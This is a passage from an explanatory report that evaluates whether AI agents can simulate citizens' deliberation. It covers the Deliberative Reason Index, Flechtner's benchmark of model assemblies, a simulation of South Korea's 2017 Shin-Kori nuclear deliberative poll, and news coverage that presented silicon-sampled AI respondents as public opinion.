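| Ada and Ben | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ada and Carla | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3)(0.9) = 0.4.

Ada and Carla disagree more than either of the other pairs, yet they raise the score the most. Ada may care most about the shopkeepers' income and Carla about the air on the main roads, and each ranks the policies accordingly. They will vote on opposite sides, but their different rankings are consistent with their different concerns. Ada and Ben agree about most of the considerations but still rank the policies quite differently. Party loyalty or a campaign slogan may have influenced one of them, or the survey may have left out something that matters to Ben.

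The 12 members of the Queensland jury form 66 pairs. Many of these pairs began like Ada and Ben, agreeing about the considerations more than their policy rankings suggested. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers, which had divided people who shared many concerns. The jury's DRI rose from −0.07 before deliberation to 0.49 afterwards.

This was an extreme case, but the DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied, by about 0.11 on average. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice. Pressure to conform is an unlikely explanation, because members answered in private and pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. But information alone can raise the DRI somewhat, so discussion may not account for the whole gain.

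The index has a weakness that matters more for models than for people. If all members give identical answers, every gap is zero and the group scores a perfect 1, although nobody had any differences to work through. Total agreement is rare among people, but copies of one model could come close to it. Flechtner therefore adds a measure of diversity, the average distance between members' answers:

$$D = \frac{1}{n_p} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

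Here *x* is a member's full set of answers, adjusted to a common scale. The distance between two members is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their answers, so it is zero if they answer every question alike.

### The range of the index

Flechtner states that the DRI runs from −1 to 1, but the printed formula can give lower values. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so the gap between a pair's two correlations can be as large as 2, and an average gap above 1 takes the index below −1. Suppose five members agree on every consideration, but two of them rank the policies in one order and three in the reverse order. Six pairs then have a gap of 2 and four have none, so the index is 1 − (2/10)(12) = −1.4. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the usual working range as 0 to 1, with random answers scoring about 0. The error probably doesn't affect Flechtner's results, since real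 groups rarely score near −1.

Differences between versions of the index could cause more trouble. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point on a graph, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on policies along the other. They then measure the point's distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal, which is the gap divided by √2. If someone put these distances into the formula above without rescaling them, the three councillors would score 0.58 instead of 0.4. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), which calculates the DRI, offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default. Scores are also strictly comparable only between groups that answered the same survey. A DRI of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, but comparing people and models can be informative when they answer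 the same survey and are scored with the same formula.

### Flechtner's benchmark

Flechtner's main evidence comes from a benchmark of simulated assemblies. In each deliberation, five AI agents discussed one topic for two rounds, speaking in random order, and each agent could read everything said so far. The temperature was set to zero, so the model always chose its most probable next token. Agents answered the DRI survey before and after the discussion. The second survey included the transcript and the agent's own earlier answers, with instructions to update its ratings and rankings.

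The 12 topics came from real citizens' assemblies on matters such as climate policy, healthcare, bioethics and urban planning, with survey data from 407 human participants. The 11 model configurations drew on five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek's V3.2 Exp. Some models took part both with and without their reasoning mode, and two configurations mixed agents from different developers. Flechtner ran every combination under three conditions:

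- **Survey only:** the agents answered the survey twice without a discussion.
- **Basic prompt:** the agents learned that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate.
- **Normative prompt:** the agents also received instructions to give reasons, respect and engage with others, aim for the common good and avoid premature consensus.

With five repetitions of each combination, there were 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs. A third of these had no discussion, which leaves 1,320 deliberations. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a conference abstract about the same benchmark, instead counts all 1,980 runs as deliberations.

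| Measure | Human groups | Model groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Diversity before deliberation | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Diversity after deliberation | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The figures for models in the last three rows are for the normative prompt.

The models' discussions scored about as high as people's on AQuA. The difference of 0.04 was just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052) after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many tests, because some tests will give impressive results by luck. This does not establish that the two averages are equal, but a difference of about a tenth of the human standard deviation hardly matters.

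However, the human figure came from Europolis, not from any of the 12 assemblies. Europolis was a Europe-wide deliberative poll whose transcripts AQuA's developers had also used to validate the program. Using Europolis mixes the difference between people and models with differences in topic and setting. It also means comparing people's speech with models' finished prose, which gives the models an advantage on a scale that gives higher scores for explicit justification.

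Flechtner also notes that discourse quality varied much less among the models, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.43 in Europolis. Averaging may explain part of this difference. Each model score covers a whole discussion of ten contributions. If the 910 human scores are for single contributions, averaging ten unrelated ones would reduce a spread of 0.43 to about 0.14 without any difference in behaviour.

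### Small gains in shared reasoning

With the normative prompt, deliberation raised the models' DRI by 0.029 more than answering the survey twice did. The basic prompt had a smaller effect that was not reliably different from zero. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on average.

An average DRI gain of 0.029 is very small for a group of five. If five agents give identical answers and one then swaps two neighbouring policies in its ranking of five, its correlation with each of the others on policies falls from 1 to 0.9, and the group's DRI falls from 1 to 0.92. The average gain in the benchmark was less than half the size of that 0.08 drop. A small effect can still be real when averaged over hundreds of runs, and this one was statistically significant after correction (p = 0.015).

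The 95% confidence interval nevertheless includes zero, running from −0.004 to 0.076. This doesn't contradict the significance test, which compares the conditions within the 12 topics that Flechtner used. The interval also allows for the choice of topics, so it shows how much the average might change with a different set. The normative prompt therefore probably helped on these topics, but the official could not count on a gain for a topic outside the benchmark, such as her congestion charge. The human average is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.026 to 0.196, so the estimate that models achieved 30% of the human gain is rough.

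Gains differed widely between topics. The largest, about 0.24, was on what to do with an old timber bridge in Fremantle, Western Australia. The effect was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that models do better on concrete, local questions, where it is fairly clear which considerations support which policy, and worse on the contested questions for which people most need deliberation.

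The evidence for this potentially important finding is thin. None of the effects on individual topics remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Flechtner describes claims about particular topics as suggestive. The classification of the topics is also doubtful. Some statements in the Fremantle survey concern whether the bridge is irreplaceable heritage, whether replacing it would diminish the town and whether people should be tied to the past. These are disagreements about values, so the best result in the benchmark may come from a contested question. The result on begging is more informative, because that topic appears to come from the Swedish study in which human groups improved.

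The human groups also had much more time and support than the model groups. Assemblies usually last for days and have facilitators and expert witnesses. Niemeyer and colleagues found that group building at the outset had the largest influence on the DRI, especially when members worked out their own principles for the discussion. Flechtner's agents had ten turns between them and no facilitator. The benchmark therefore compares a full assembly with a short chat, and a longer, better-organised simulation might do better or worse.

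Human groups do not always succeed either. Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, analysed 22 forums with 427 participants and found a significant rise in the DRI in 14 of them. Gains tended to be weaker or absent where members expected to vote, where interested parties took part or where the forum strongly influenced the decision. A single failed run therefore does not distinguish a model group from a human one, so the comparison has to use averages.

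### Agents that start out alike

The model groups and human groups differed much more in diversity than in DRI gains. Before deliberating, the model groups were about a third as diverse as the human groups. Much of this difference comes from the design. In most model groups, all five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions and a temperature of zero, which is a bit like having one person fill in the survey five times. In principle, the agents should have given the same answers, and the diversity they did show may be little more than irregularity in how the models run.

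This is still useful, because the official's first idea was to run five copies of one model. The mixed groups, with agents from different developers, are better evidence on whether models in general lack different perspectives. Their diversity was about 9.5, which is higher but still only half the human figure. Flechtner attributes the similarity to overlapping training data and similar training methods.

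During deliberation, the human groups' diversity fell by 1.21 (about 6%), while the model groups' diversity rose by 0.26 with the normative prompt and 0.37 with the basic one (about 4% to 6%). Flechtner describes this as a reversal of the human pattern, in which people with different views move towards a shared understanding. But the model agents began with almost the same answers, so they had little room to move closer together, and most changes to one agent's answers would move it away from the others. The small rise in diversity is therefore weak evidence about how they respond to arguments.

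The transcripts show the lack of disagreement more directly. According to Flechtner, the agents acknowledged one another's points, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policy plans together. They rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged one another's basic assumptions, and when they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same position. The agents probably agreed before the discussion began, but an official who read such a transcript might conclude that reasonable people, having heard all sides, tend to agree on a charge with exemptions.

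Flechtner suggests that models may start with the shared understanding that an assembly has to build. If so, their DRI may have been high from the start, with little room to improve, and a small gain would be weaker evidence against them. Checking this would require the starting scores as well as the gains. Either way, the transcript would be of limited use to the official, because she cannot learn what divides the shopkeepers from the residents by reading agents that never disagreed.

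### Giving the agents different views

The obvious remedy is persona prompting, which means instructing each agent to answer as a person with a given set of views. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 deliberations, with two models and three of the topics: the Fremantle bridge, Swiss healthcare and Australia's energy future. The personas contained no ages, jobs or other personal details. Flechtner built them from the answers of real assembly members in four steps:

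1. An algorithm sorted the members on each topic into five clusters with similar ratings of the considerations.
2. For each cluster, Flechtner selected the five considerations on which it differed most from the average member.
3. A model turned these into a short description of a viewpoint. Another model then had to identify at least three of the five considerations from the description alone, or the first model had to rewrite it.
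4. Each of the five agents in a group received one of the five descriptions.

This raised the groups' diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure of 18.8. But their DRI fell by 0.058, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.456).

Flechtner then looked separately at the two kinds of agreement behind the DRI. In the human assemblies on these topics, average agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and by 0.104 on policies. Among the agents with personas, it rose by 0.066 on considerations but hardly changed on policies (−0.008). Flechtner infers that people revise their preferences to fit the considerations they share, whereas models tend to revise their considerations to fit their preferences.

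The instructions may offer a simpler explanation. Flechtner grouped members by considerations alone so that agents would work out their own policy preferences. But the model that wrote the descriptions also had to state which policies each viewpoint would support or oppose. One description for the Swiss topic, for instance, includes support for income-based contributions and government control of drug prices. The agents were then instructed to "Adopt this viewpoint consistently", in their survey answers as well as in the discussion. An agent that kept its policy ranking was therefore following its instructions. It was freer to change its ratings of most considerations in the survey, because they were not among the five used to write its description.

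The personas were also more extreme than the members of an ordinary assembly. Each persona emphasised whatever set its cluster apart, and every cluster got one seat regardless of its size. On the energy topic, the clusters had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members, so one person's unusual view carried as much weight as a view that 14 people shared. Nobody knows whether human groups with such sharp divisions would have improved their DRI.

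Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory. It shows that these personas, with these instructions, did not reproduce what happens in human assemblies, but it does not support the broader claim in the paper's abstract that engineered diversity fails to restore the human pattern. Veri is pursuing a related approach in *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, where models take on patterns of argument that researchers observed in real assemblies.

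### Single models compared with assembly members

Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri, who later released the DRI software, had already tested individual models in 2025. They gave the survey to 54 models and compared the results with those of 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations. The people's average DRI was 0.34 and the models' was 0.18. People did better in 19 of the 24 cases. Flechtner uses this study as a second source of evidence.

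A single respondent's DRI depends on the rest of the group, because it shows whether the respondent's agreement with each other member on considerations matches their agreement on policies. A low score for a model therefore means that it connects considerations to policies differently from the people in that assembly. This is closely related to whether the model reasons like a human, and it matters if someone wants a model to speak for absent citizens. A low score does not show that the model's answers are incoherent when considered by themselves.

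The people also had an advantage because they answered after deliberating, while the models had not even read a transcript. If deliberation raised the 24 human groups' scores by about 0.10, as it did for the 12 assemblies in Flechtner's benchmark, they would have averaged about 0.24 beforehand, which would remove more than half of the difference between them and the models. Comparing the models with people who had not attended would be fairer, and would show how much of the models' shortfall is common to anyone who was not there.

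The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. People consistently outperformed 23 of the 54 models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average across the cases. With only 24 cases, the study may have missed differences between people and those 31 models, but its results still rule out a general claim that models fall short of assembly members. Larger, newer and reasoning-trained models did not do systematically better, which fits Flechtner's argument that progress on checkable questions need not carry over to contested ones.

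### The "deliberative deficit"

Flechtner treats discourse quality, a gain in DRI and diversity as necessary conditions for deliberation, though meeting all three would not prove that a system deliberates. Flechtner finds that models pass on discourse quality, give inconsistent results on the DRI and fail on diversity. The combined failure on the last two is what Flechtner calls a "deliberative deficit". The recommendation that follows is to use models to support human deliberation and not to count them as assembly members.

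This is too demanding as a strict test. Eight of the 22 forums that Veri and Niemeyer analysed had no significant rise in the DRI, and few people would say that none of those eight groups deliberated. A group of like-minded neighbours would also struggle to meet the diversity condition. The measures work better as separate pieces of evidence. The most convincing result is that groups of models with little diversity and hardly any gain in shared reasoning scored almost the same as people on discourse quality. The official therefore cannot infer from a courteous, well-argued transcript that the participants brought different views or learned anything from one another.

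Even a large rise in the DRI would not show whether models reason together as people do. The index measures a pattern in survey answers, and Flechtner acknowledges that a model might produce that pattern without integrating anyone's perspective. People might too, but researchers have other grounds for thinking that assembly members listened and reconsidered. The index also does not measure who dominated the discussion or what people conveyed through stories rather than arguments.

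The two sets of results are not fully independent. Flechtner, Kreia Umbelino and Veri all work at the Centre for Democracy Studies (ZDA) in Switzerland, and Veri helped develop the DRI. *Triage against the Machine*, ZDA's project description, mentioned in advance an expectation that models might have difficulty matching human deliberative reasoning. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, particularly as the benchmark's code and the DRI software are public, but a replication by another group would make them more convincing. That replication should include more topics, since most existing surveys come from Western countries and many from Australia.

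A replication would also need newer models. Flechtner's benchmark stops at the generation of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it does not cover GPT-6 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 or anything released since. Jang and colleagues tested those three in simulated deliberations but did not use the DRI. Newer models may generate more points about care workers and bus timetables, but nobody has yet shown whether five of them would differ over a congestion charge as five residents do.

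## Simulating South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on nuclear reactors

The transport official may care more about what a group concludes than how it reasons. If a simulated panel could predict what residents would think of a congestion charge after a month of study, it would give her a cheap preview of a real panel's conclusions. Testing this requires a real panel whose opinions were recorded at each stage, and models that go through the same stages. Jang and colleagues ran such a test using a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on two unfinished nuclear reactors.

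### The poll on Shin-Kori 5 and 6

President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 with a pledge to phase out nuclear power. In June his government decided to stop work on Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors near the city of Ulsan, and to hold a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction or end it for good. The reactors were 28.8% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, described the choice in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* as "a contested political decision raising value questions".

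A committee ran four rounds of surveys, beginning with phone interviews of about 20,000 people, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Participedia, an online collection of public participation cases, describes what followed. Of those interviewed, 5,981 were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 of them at random, matching the larger sample's mix of sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. They received 11 video lectures and a 70-page sourcebook in which each side wrote its own chapter. From 13 to 15 October they met in Cheonan for four sessions, each with presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to experts.

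*A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) reports that each participant received 850,000 won and that hiring organisers to run the poll cost about 2 billion won (less than $2 million). The participants' average score on a knowledge test rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0. Many still complained that they had too little time to talk, partly because each group spent much of its hour agreeing on questions for the experts.

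Choi gives the panel's answers in *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts*. The last column below, which leaves out undecided people, is the measure Jang and colleagues use.

| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After studying the materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
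| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

(Choi's table prints the last figure for halting as 35.4%, but it also lists a rise of 8.7 points from 30.7%, which gives 39.4%.)

During the three-day session, many people formed an opinion, and support for resuming rose by 12.5 points and support for halting by 8.7. These gains nearly matched the proportions of the existing split, so the share for resuming among those with an opinion (last column) hardly changed. Individual participants also moved in both directions, and *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) reports that learning deepened political divides on the issue.

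When asked a final question without an undecided option, 59.5% of the panel chose to resume construction and 40.5% chose to halt it. However, Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that 53.2% of the panel also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, and only 9.7% wanted to expand it. Isozaki (2018) infers in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* that participants wanted less nuclear power but thought the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. Moon accepted the result and asked those who had supported his pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

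### Six models in the panel's place

The committee published anonymous records from the first survey. For each of six models, Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from these records, choosing records so that the respondents matched the panel in sex, age and initial opinion. Each agent's instructions gave its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion on the reactors, which the model had to supply.

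The agents then went through four steps:

1. They chose between resuming and halting construction.
2. They read a short summary of each side's case and chose again.
3. They debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds. In each round, every agent read the transcript so far and added two to four sentences.
4. They chose again, in private, after each round.

| Share for resuming | Before information | After the summaries | After the debate | After a monologue |
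|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel recommended finishing the reactors. After the debate, all six simulated panels had a majority for abandoning them, although GPT-4.1 mini's majority was less than two points and could be due to chance. Random votes would have given about 50% support for finishing the reactors, closer to the real panel's 59.2% than any model's result.

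Only Claude Haiku started close enough to the panel for chance to explain the difference. Part of the starting error may come from the temperature setting of zero, at which a model gives its most probable answer. If a model correctly estimates that 57% of people with a certain profile want to resume construction, all its agents with that profile will choose to resume, and the other 43% will not be represented. But when Jang and colleagues let GPT-6 Sol's answers vary in a separate survey on other policies, the answers were no closer to public opinion.

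The models were much better at ranking groups by how favourable they were than at estimating how many people in each group held a view. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Their estimates of how many people in each group held a view had average errors of 10 to 32 points.

After reading the summaries, five of the six models moved towards halting, while the panel had moved slightly towards resuming during its study period. The summaries may be partly responsible. Jang and colleagues made them equal in length, but the one for halting ends by answering the other side's main argument: "The long-term risk exceeds the sunk cost." The one for resuming has no such reply. Having a group of Koreans read the same two summaries would show whether the models or the texts caused the shift.

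The panel's share barely changed, so a program that copied each respondent's first answer and ignored the debate would have finished about two points from the real result. A match would therefore have been weak evidence that a model could simulate deliberation. But the simulations missed this easy target by 10 to 29 points, which is strong evidence that they could not predict the outcome.

The results were no better when agents could remain undecided. At the start, between 11% and 67% of agents were undecided, depending on the model, compared with 35.8% of the panel. GPT-4.1 mini came close, at 37%. After the debate, at least 13% of each model's agents would have had to change their answers to match the panel's split between resuming, halting and undecided.

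The models might also have recalled the real outcome from their training. When Jang and colleagues asked about it directly, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with invented place names and no date. No model's final share came more than two points closer to the panel's, so recall does not explain the mismatch. Recall may even have helped some models, because GPT-6 Luna's final share fell from 45.0% to 18.7% and Claude Haiku's from 36.9% to 20.3%. However, the invented setting also removed facts about the region that a real citizen would know, which may also explain these drops. Either way, the official should not expect a model to do better on a local charge absent from its training data.

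### The sealed monologue

Agents often changed sides during the debates. An observer would naturally attribute this to the arguments they had read, especially since the agents referred to one another's points. To test this, Jang and colleagues reran the discussion stage with each agent alone. In this "sealed monologue", an agent spoke for the same three rounds with the same instructions, but its transcript contained only its own earlier contributions. If other agents' arguments had caused the changes, most of them should have disappeared.

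The last column of the table shows that the final shares after the monologues were within nine points of those after the debates, and within three points for four of the six models. With GPT-6 Luna, 34% of agents ended the debate on a different side from the one they had chosen after the summaries, and 35% switched sides after talking only to themselves.

Jang and colleagues had found the same pattern in debates on other Korean policies. Each room had six agents, three on each side of a question according to their own survey answers. On whether to put environmental protection ahead of economic growth, GPT-6 Sol's rooms ended with an average of 5.70 agents for the environment after both debates and monologues. For five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues across the questions was small enough to rule out an effect of more than half an agent per room.

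The researchers also compared the rooms individually, because opposite effects in different rooms can cancel out in an average. With GPT-6 Sol, a room's debate and monologue results differed by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue did. Most of this extra difference came from one question, whether to protect the environment through stronger penalties or voluntary efforts, where it was 1.20 agents. This was the only question on which GPT-6 Sol's agents had been fairly evenly divided in the survey. Other agents' arguments therefore had some effect, mainly where the model had no strong leaning.

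Chance could also have produced some of the movement. On most questions, few agents had chosen the less popular side, and some of those few might have answered differently if asked again. The researchers checked this by repeating the survey without speeches. GPT-6 Sol's agents changed 16% of their answers, but the rooms stayed close to three against three. A clear majority formed only when the agents gave speeches, even if they addressed no one.

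This probably happened because the agents were not reminded of their private survey answers. When an agent that had chosen to halt construction began its first speech, it saw its profile, the materials and the two positions, but not its own choice. It could easily write in favour of the other side and then answer the next survey with that speech in view. It is a stretch to call this changing its mind, because the agent had no record of its earlier opinion.

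The control shows that agents changing sides after exchanging arguments is not enough evidence that a simulated debate persuaded them. It does not prove that people differ from the models in this respect. Koreans on the panel read, watched lectures and thought for themselves as well as talking to one another, and the surveys cannot separate the effects of these activities. Some panelists might have reached the same opinions without the discussions.

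### Reminders and labels

If agents change sides because they have no record of their opinions, a reminder should make them do so less often. Jang and colleagues added one line to the first speaking prompt, stating which side the agent supported. In the policy debates, this reduced the share of agents that changed sides from 40% to 49%, depending on the model, to at most 15%, and to zero for GPT-6 Sol.

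Agents kept their positions mainly because they could see their own speeches. In a further test with GPT-6 Sol, agents argued an assigned side in an opening speech, and none later changed sides. When the researchers hid agents' own speeches from them during the survey, 47% changed sides. Hiding the speeches of another agent on the same side had no effect. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder may also have worked as an instruction, since "You support" a position can mean "argue for it". Flechtner's personas raised the same difficulty because they were instructed to keep their viewpoint consistently.

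Reminders also brought the nuclear simulation closer to the real result, with final shares between 43.2% and 53.8%. This time, each reminder gave the real respondent's answer from the first survey, and agents whose respondents had been undecided received none. The improvement requires no better simulation of deliberation. Suppose every agent with a reminder ended on the side it named, while the remaining 35.8% divided as all agents had done in the ordinary debate. With *d* as the share for resuming in that debate, the final share would be

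$$36.6\% + 0.358 \times d$$

For GPT-6 Luna, *d* is 45.0%, so the formula gives 52.7%, and the actual result was 52.8%. The formula comes within about one point of the actual result for four of the six models. The simulation moved closer to the panel mainly because the researchers gave it part of the panel's answers.

Another test examined how agents responded to an argument's source. Each agent received one argument against its current position on the reactors. The wording stayed the same, but the label attributed the argument to the agent itself, an expert, another participant or nobody.

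| Agents who switched sides | Another participant | Expert | No source | Own earlier speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.1% | 33.5% | 74.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.0% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.5% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 9.8% | 21.5% | 37.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7% | 14.7% | 36.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 11.2% | 16.3% | 42.4% | 84.9% |

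Jang and colleagues conclude that agents discount what their peers say. The agents do, but in every model they also followed an expert less often than an argument with no source. It would be strange for people to find an argument less convincing because an expert made it. A better explanation may be that agents treat an unattributed argument as a clue to what they are supposed to think, and that attributing it to someone else removes the clue. The high figures for "own earlier speech" also fit this explanation. An agent told that it has just argued for resuming construction has good reason to infer that its character supports resuming, whatever the argument's merits.

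None of this is visible in how the agents talk. Jang and colleagues scored ten of GPT-6 Sol's policy debates in which about half the agents changed sides and 30 in which no agent did. The debates with no changes scored slightly higher on justification, 1.98 against 1.94 out of 3, and much higher on respect, 1.95 against 1.25 out of 2. They scored lower only on appeals to the common good. Two of the researchers scored a sample of speeches by hand and often disagreed about justification, so small differences on that scale mean little. They agreed much better about respect.

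### Where simulated debaters drift

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had already noticed that simulated debaters tend to drift in a particular direction. They generated 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent was told only "You are an American", which was meant to reveal the model's own leaning. All the agents rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10 as the debate went on.

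The third agent's ratings stayed the same, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them. On three of the four topics, the model leaned towards the Democratic view, so the Republican agents shifted most. The drift persisted without the third agent, and two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other. People often become more polarised after talking with their own side, as Labour and Conservative supporters did when discussing government policies in a British experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite.

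The researchers then retrained the model on 2,000 answers from a Republican character, 20 for each of 100 political questions. When the original characters debated again on the retrained model, with their instructions unchanged, both Democrats and Republicans shifted towards the Republican view. This is good evidence that the choice of model influences a simulation's result. The models were GPT-3.5 and two small open ones, all now old, but the results from Korea suggest that newer models have the same problem.

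The Korean results also complicate the idea that agents return to the model's own view. When told only that it was a Korean citizen, GPT-6 Sol always chose to develop renewable energy before recycling technology. With full characters, 88% of its agents chose recycling first, and balanced rooms of six ended with an average of 4.5 agents favouring recycling. Rooms on another climate question also ended on the opposite side from the generic citizen. So the agents drifted towards the view the model gave most characters, which could differ from the view it gave without a character. A city that wanted to correct for a model's bias could not measure that bias just by asking the model for its opinion.

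### Korean personas and national surveys

A simulated panel should also resemble the public before deliberation begins. Jang and colleagues tested this with 640 fictional Koreans from an existing collection, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each also had a written life story. They answered eight questions on the environment and the low birth rate, taken from two national surveys with about 3,000 respondents each.

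GPT-6 Sol's personas missed the public's answers by an average of 31 percentage points, and the other five models' personas missed by 23 to 31 points. All of GPT-6 Sol's personas put flexible work for parents ahead of higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of the public. Only 11% of them preferred tax benefits to cash support for families, compared with 56% of the public. The public was fairly evenly divided on most of the questions, so guessing 50% every time would have missed by an average of only nine points.

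Adding life stories to the personas' demographic details did not bring the answers closer to what Koreans think. The average gap was 41 points without any persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 with the full story. The life stories might still make a transcript more believable to the official.

The personas also got differences between groups wrong. The researchers made 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, to check whether the group that favoured a policy more in the survey also favoured it more in the simulation. The order matched in 49 comparisons, was reversed in 51, and was tied in ten, which is no better than chance. The same model had ordered all 21 pairs of groups correctly in the reactor simulation. Unlike the 640 personas, the agents in that simulation had a party affiliation, which probably helped because the issue divided the parties.

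The personas' answers also varied less than real people's. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol's personas the original environmental questionnaire, in which people pick their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region made the same two choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two such personas. If the official simulated ten young women with degrees from one district, all ten might give the same opinion.

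The mismatch persisted through several changes to the test, including the use of American personas. On abortion, for example, 97% of GPT-6 Sol's American personas chose the position that 61% of real respondents held.

### A thin version of three days

Some of these failures may be specific to this simulation. Jang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, and they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to score transcripts but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 to play citizens. Stronger models with reasoning turned on might estimate public opinion better, although nobody has tested them this way. Among the models tested, however, newer ones had no clear advantage, and the older GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the real panel.

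The simulated event also included much less information and discussion than the original. Two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each replaced the sourcebook and lectures, and 18 short speeches per group replaced four hours of conversation. The agents had no moderators and could not question an expert. More material might have helped, since the models' answers clearly changed in response to what they read. But more material alone would not fix the opinions the agents started with, which were already wrong.

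The profiles also contained only five facts each, from which a model could infer little about whether someone trusts engineers or lives within sight of a reactor. A long interview with each respondent might provide much more information. But the official would then have to find and interview the residents whose participation she had hoped to avoid, which would remove much of the saving.

The comparison with the panel uses only one poll about one yes-or-no question. Jang and colleagues had only the panel's totals for the later surveys, so they could not check whether each agent changed its answer when the corresponding respondent did. A simulation could match every total even if the wrong agents changed their answers. A more demanding and informative test would use polls where opinion shifted sharply and each participant's answers were recorded at every stage.

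### Finding arguments

Jang and colleagues still think simulated debates can be used to find arguments and perspectives for people to examine. In the policy debates, GPT-6 Sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 by the end, and 76% of them gave reasons for both sides. An argument can be worth considering even if too many or too few agents made it. The official might learn from such a debate that a charge could deter volunteers who drive elderly people to hospital, and she could check this even if no resident had raised it.

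The researchers could not test this use because their surveys recorded opinions, not reasons. Testing it would require comparing the arguments in a simulation with those people make in a real discussion of the same issue. The Shin-Kori poll might provide material for this, since Kim and colleagues report that the organisers broadcast the whole process live. The comparison should count the arguments missing from the simulation as well as those it included, because a reader cannot notice a missing argument in a long and varied transcript.

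The official would also need evidence that the simulation improves on asking a single model to list every argument for and against the charge. Nobody has shown that six agents in conversation would find more arguments. If she wanted to know which residents hold each view, she would need stronger evidence, because a fictional care worker may make an argument that no real care worker would make. Until she has that evidence, she can ask care workers about the arguments, but she can't assume they hold them.

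## AI-simulated survey respondents reported as public opinion

If the transport official simulates a panel herself, she knows that no resident took part, but someone who reads about a simulation in the news may not realise that. On 19 March 2026, the American news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at the nonprofit Heartland Forward. The centre was launching a campaign to halve deaths linked to pregnancy and childbirth, and Walton wanted states to lead it. In support, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited "new findings" by a firm called Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru had used silicon sampling, in which AI personas answer the questions in place of human respondents, and had not interviewed anyone.

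### What a reader could have noticed

Axios at first named Aaru without explaining what kind of firm it was. It later added the words "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change. The note is undated, but *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026), an essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht in The Straits Times, already mentioned it on 7 April. Weatherby and Recht point out that readers who clicked through the links could have discovered the simulation.

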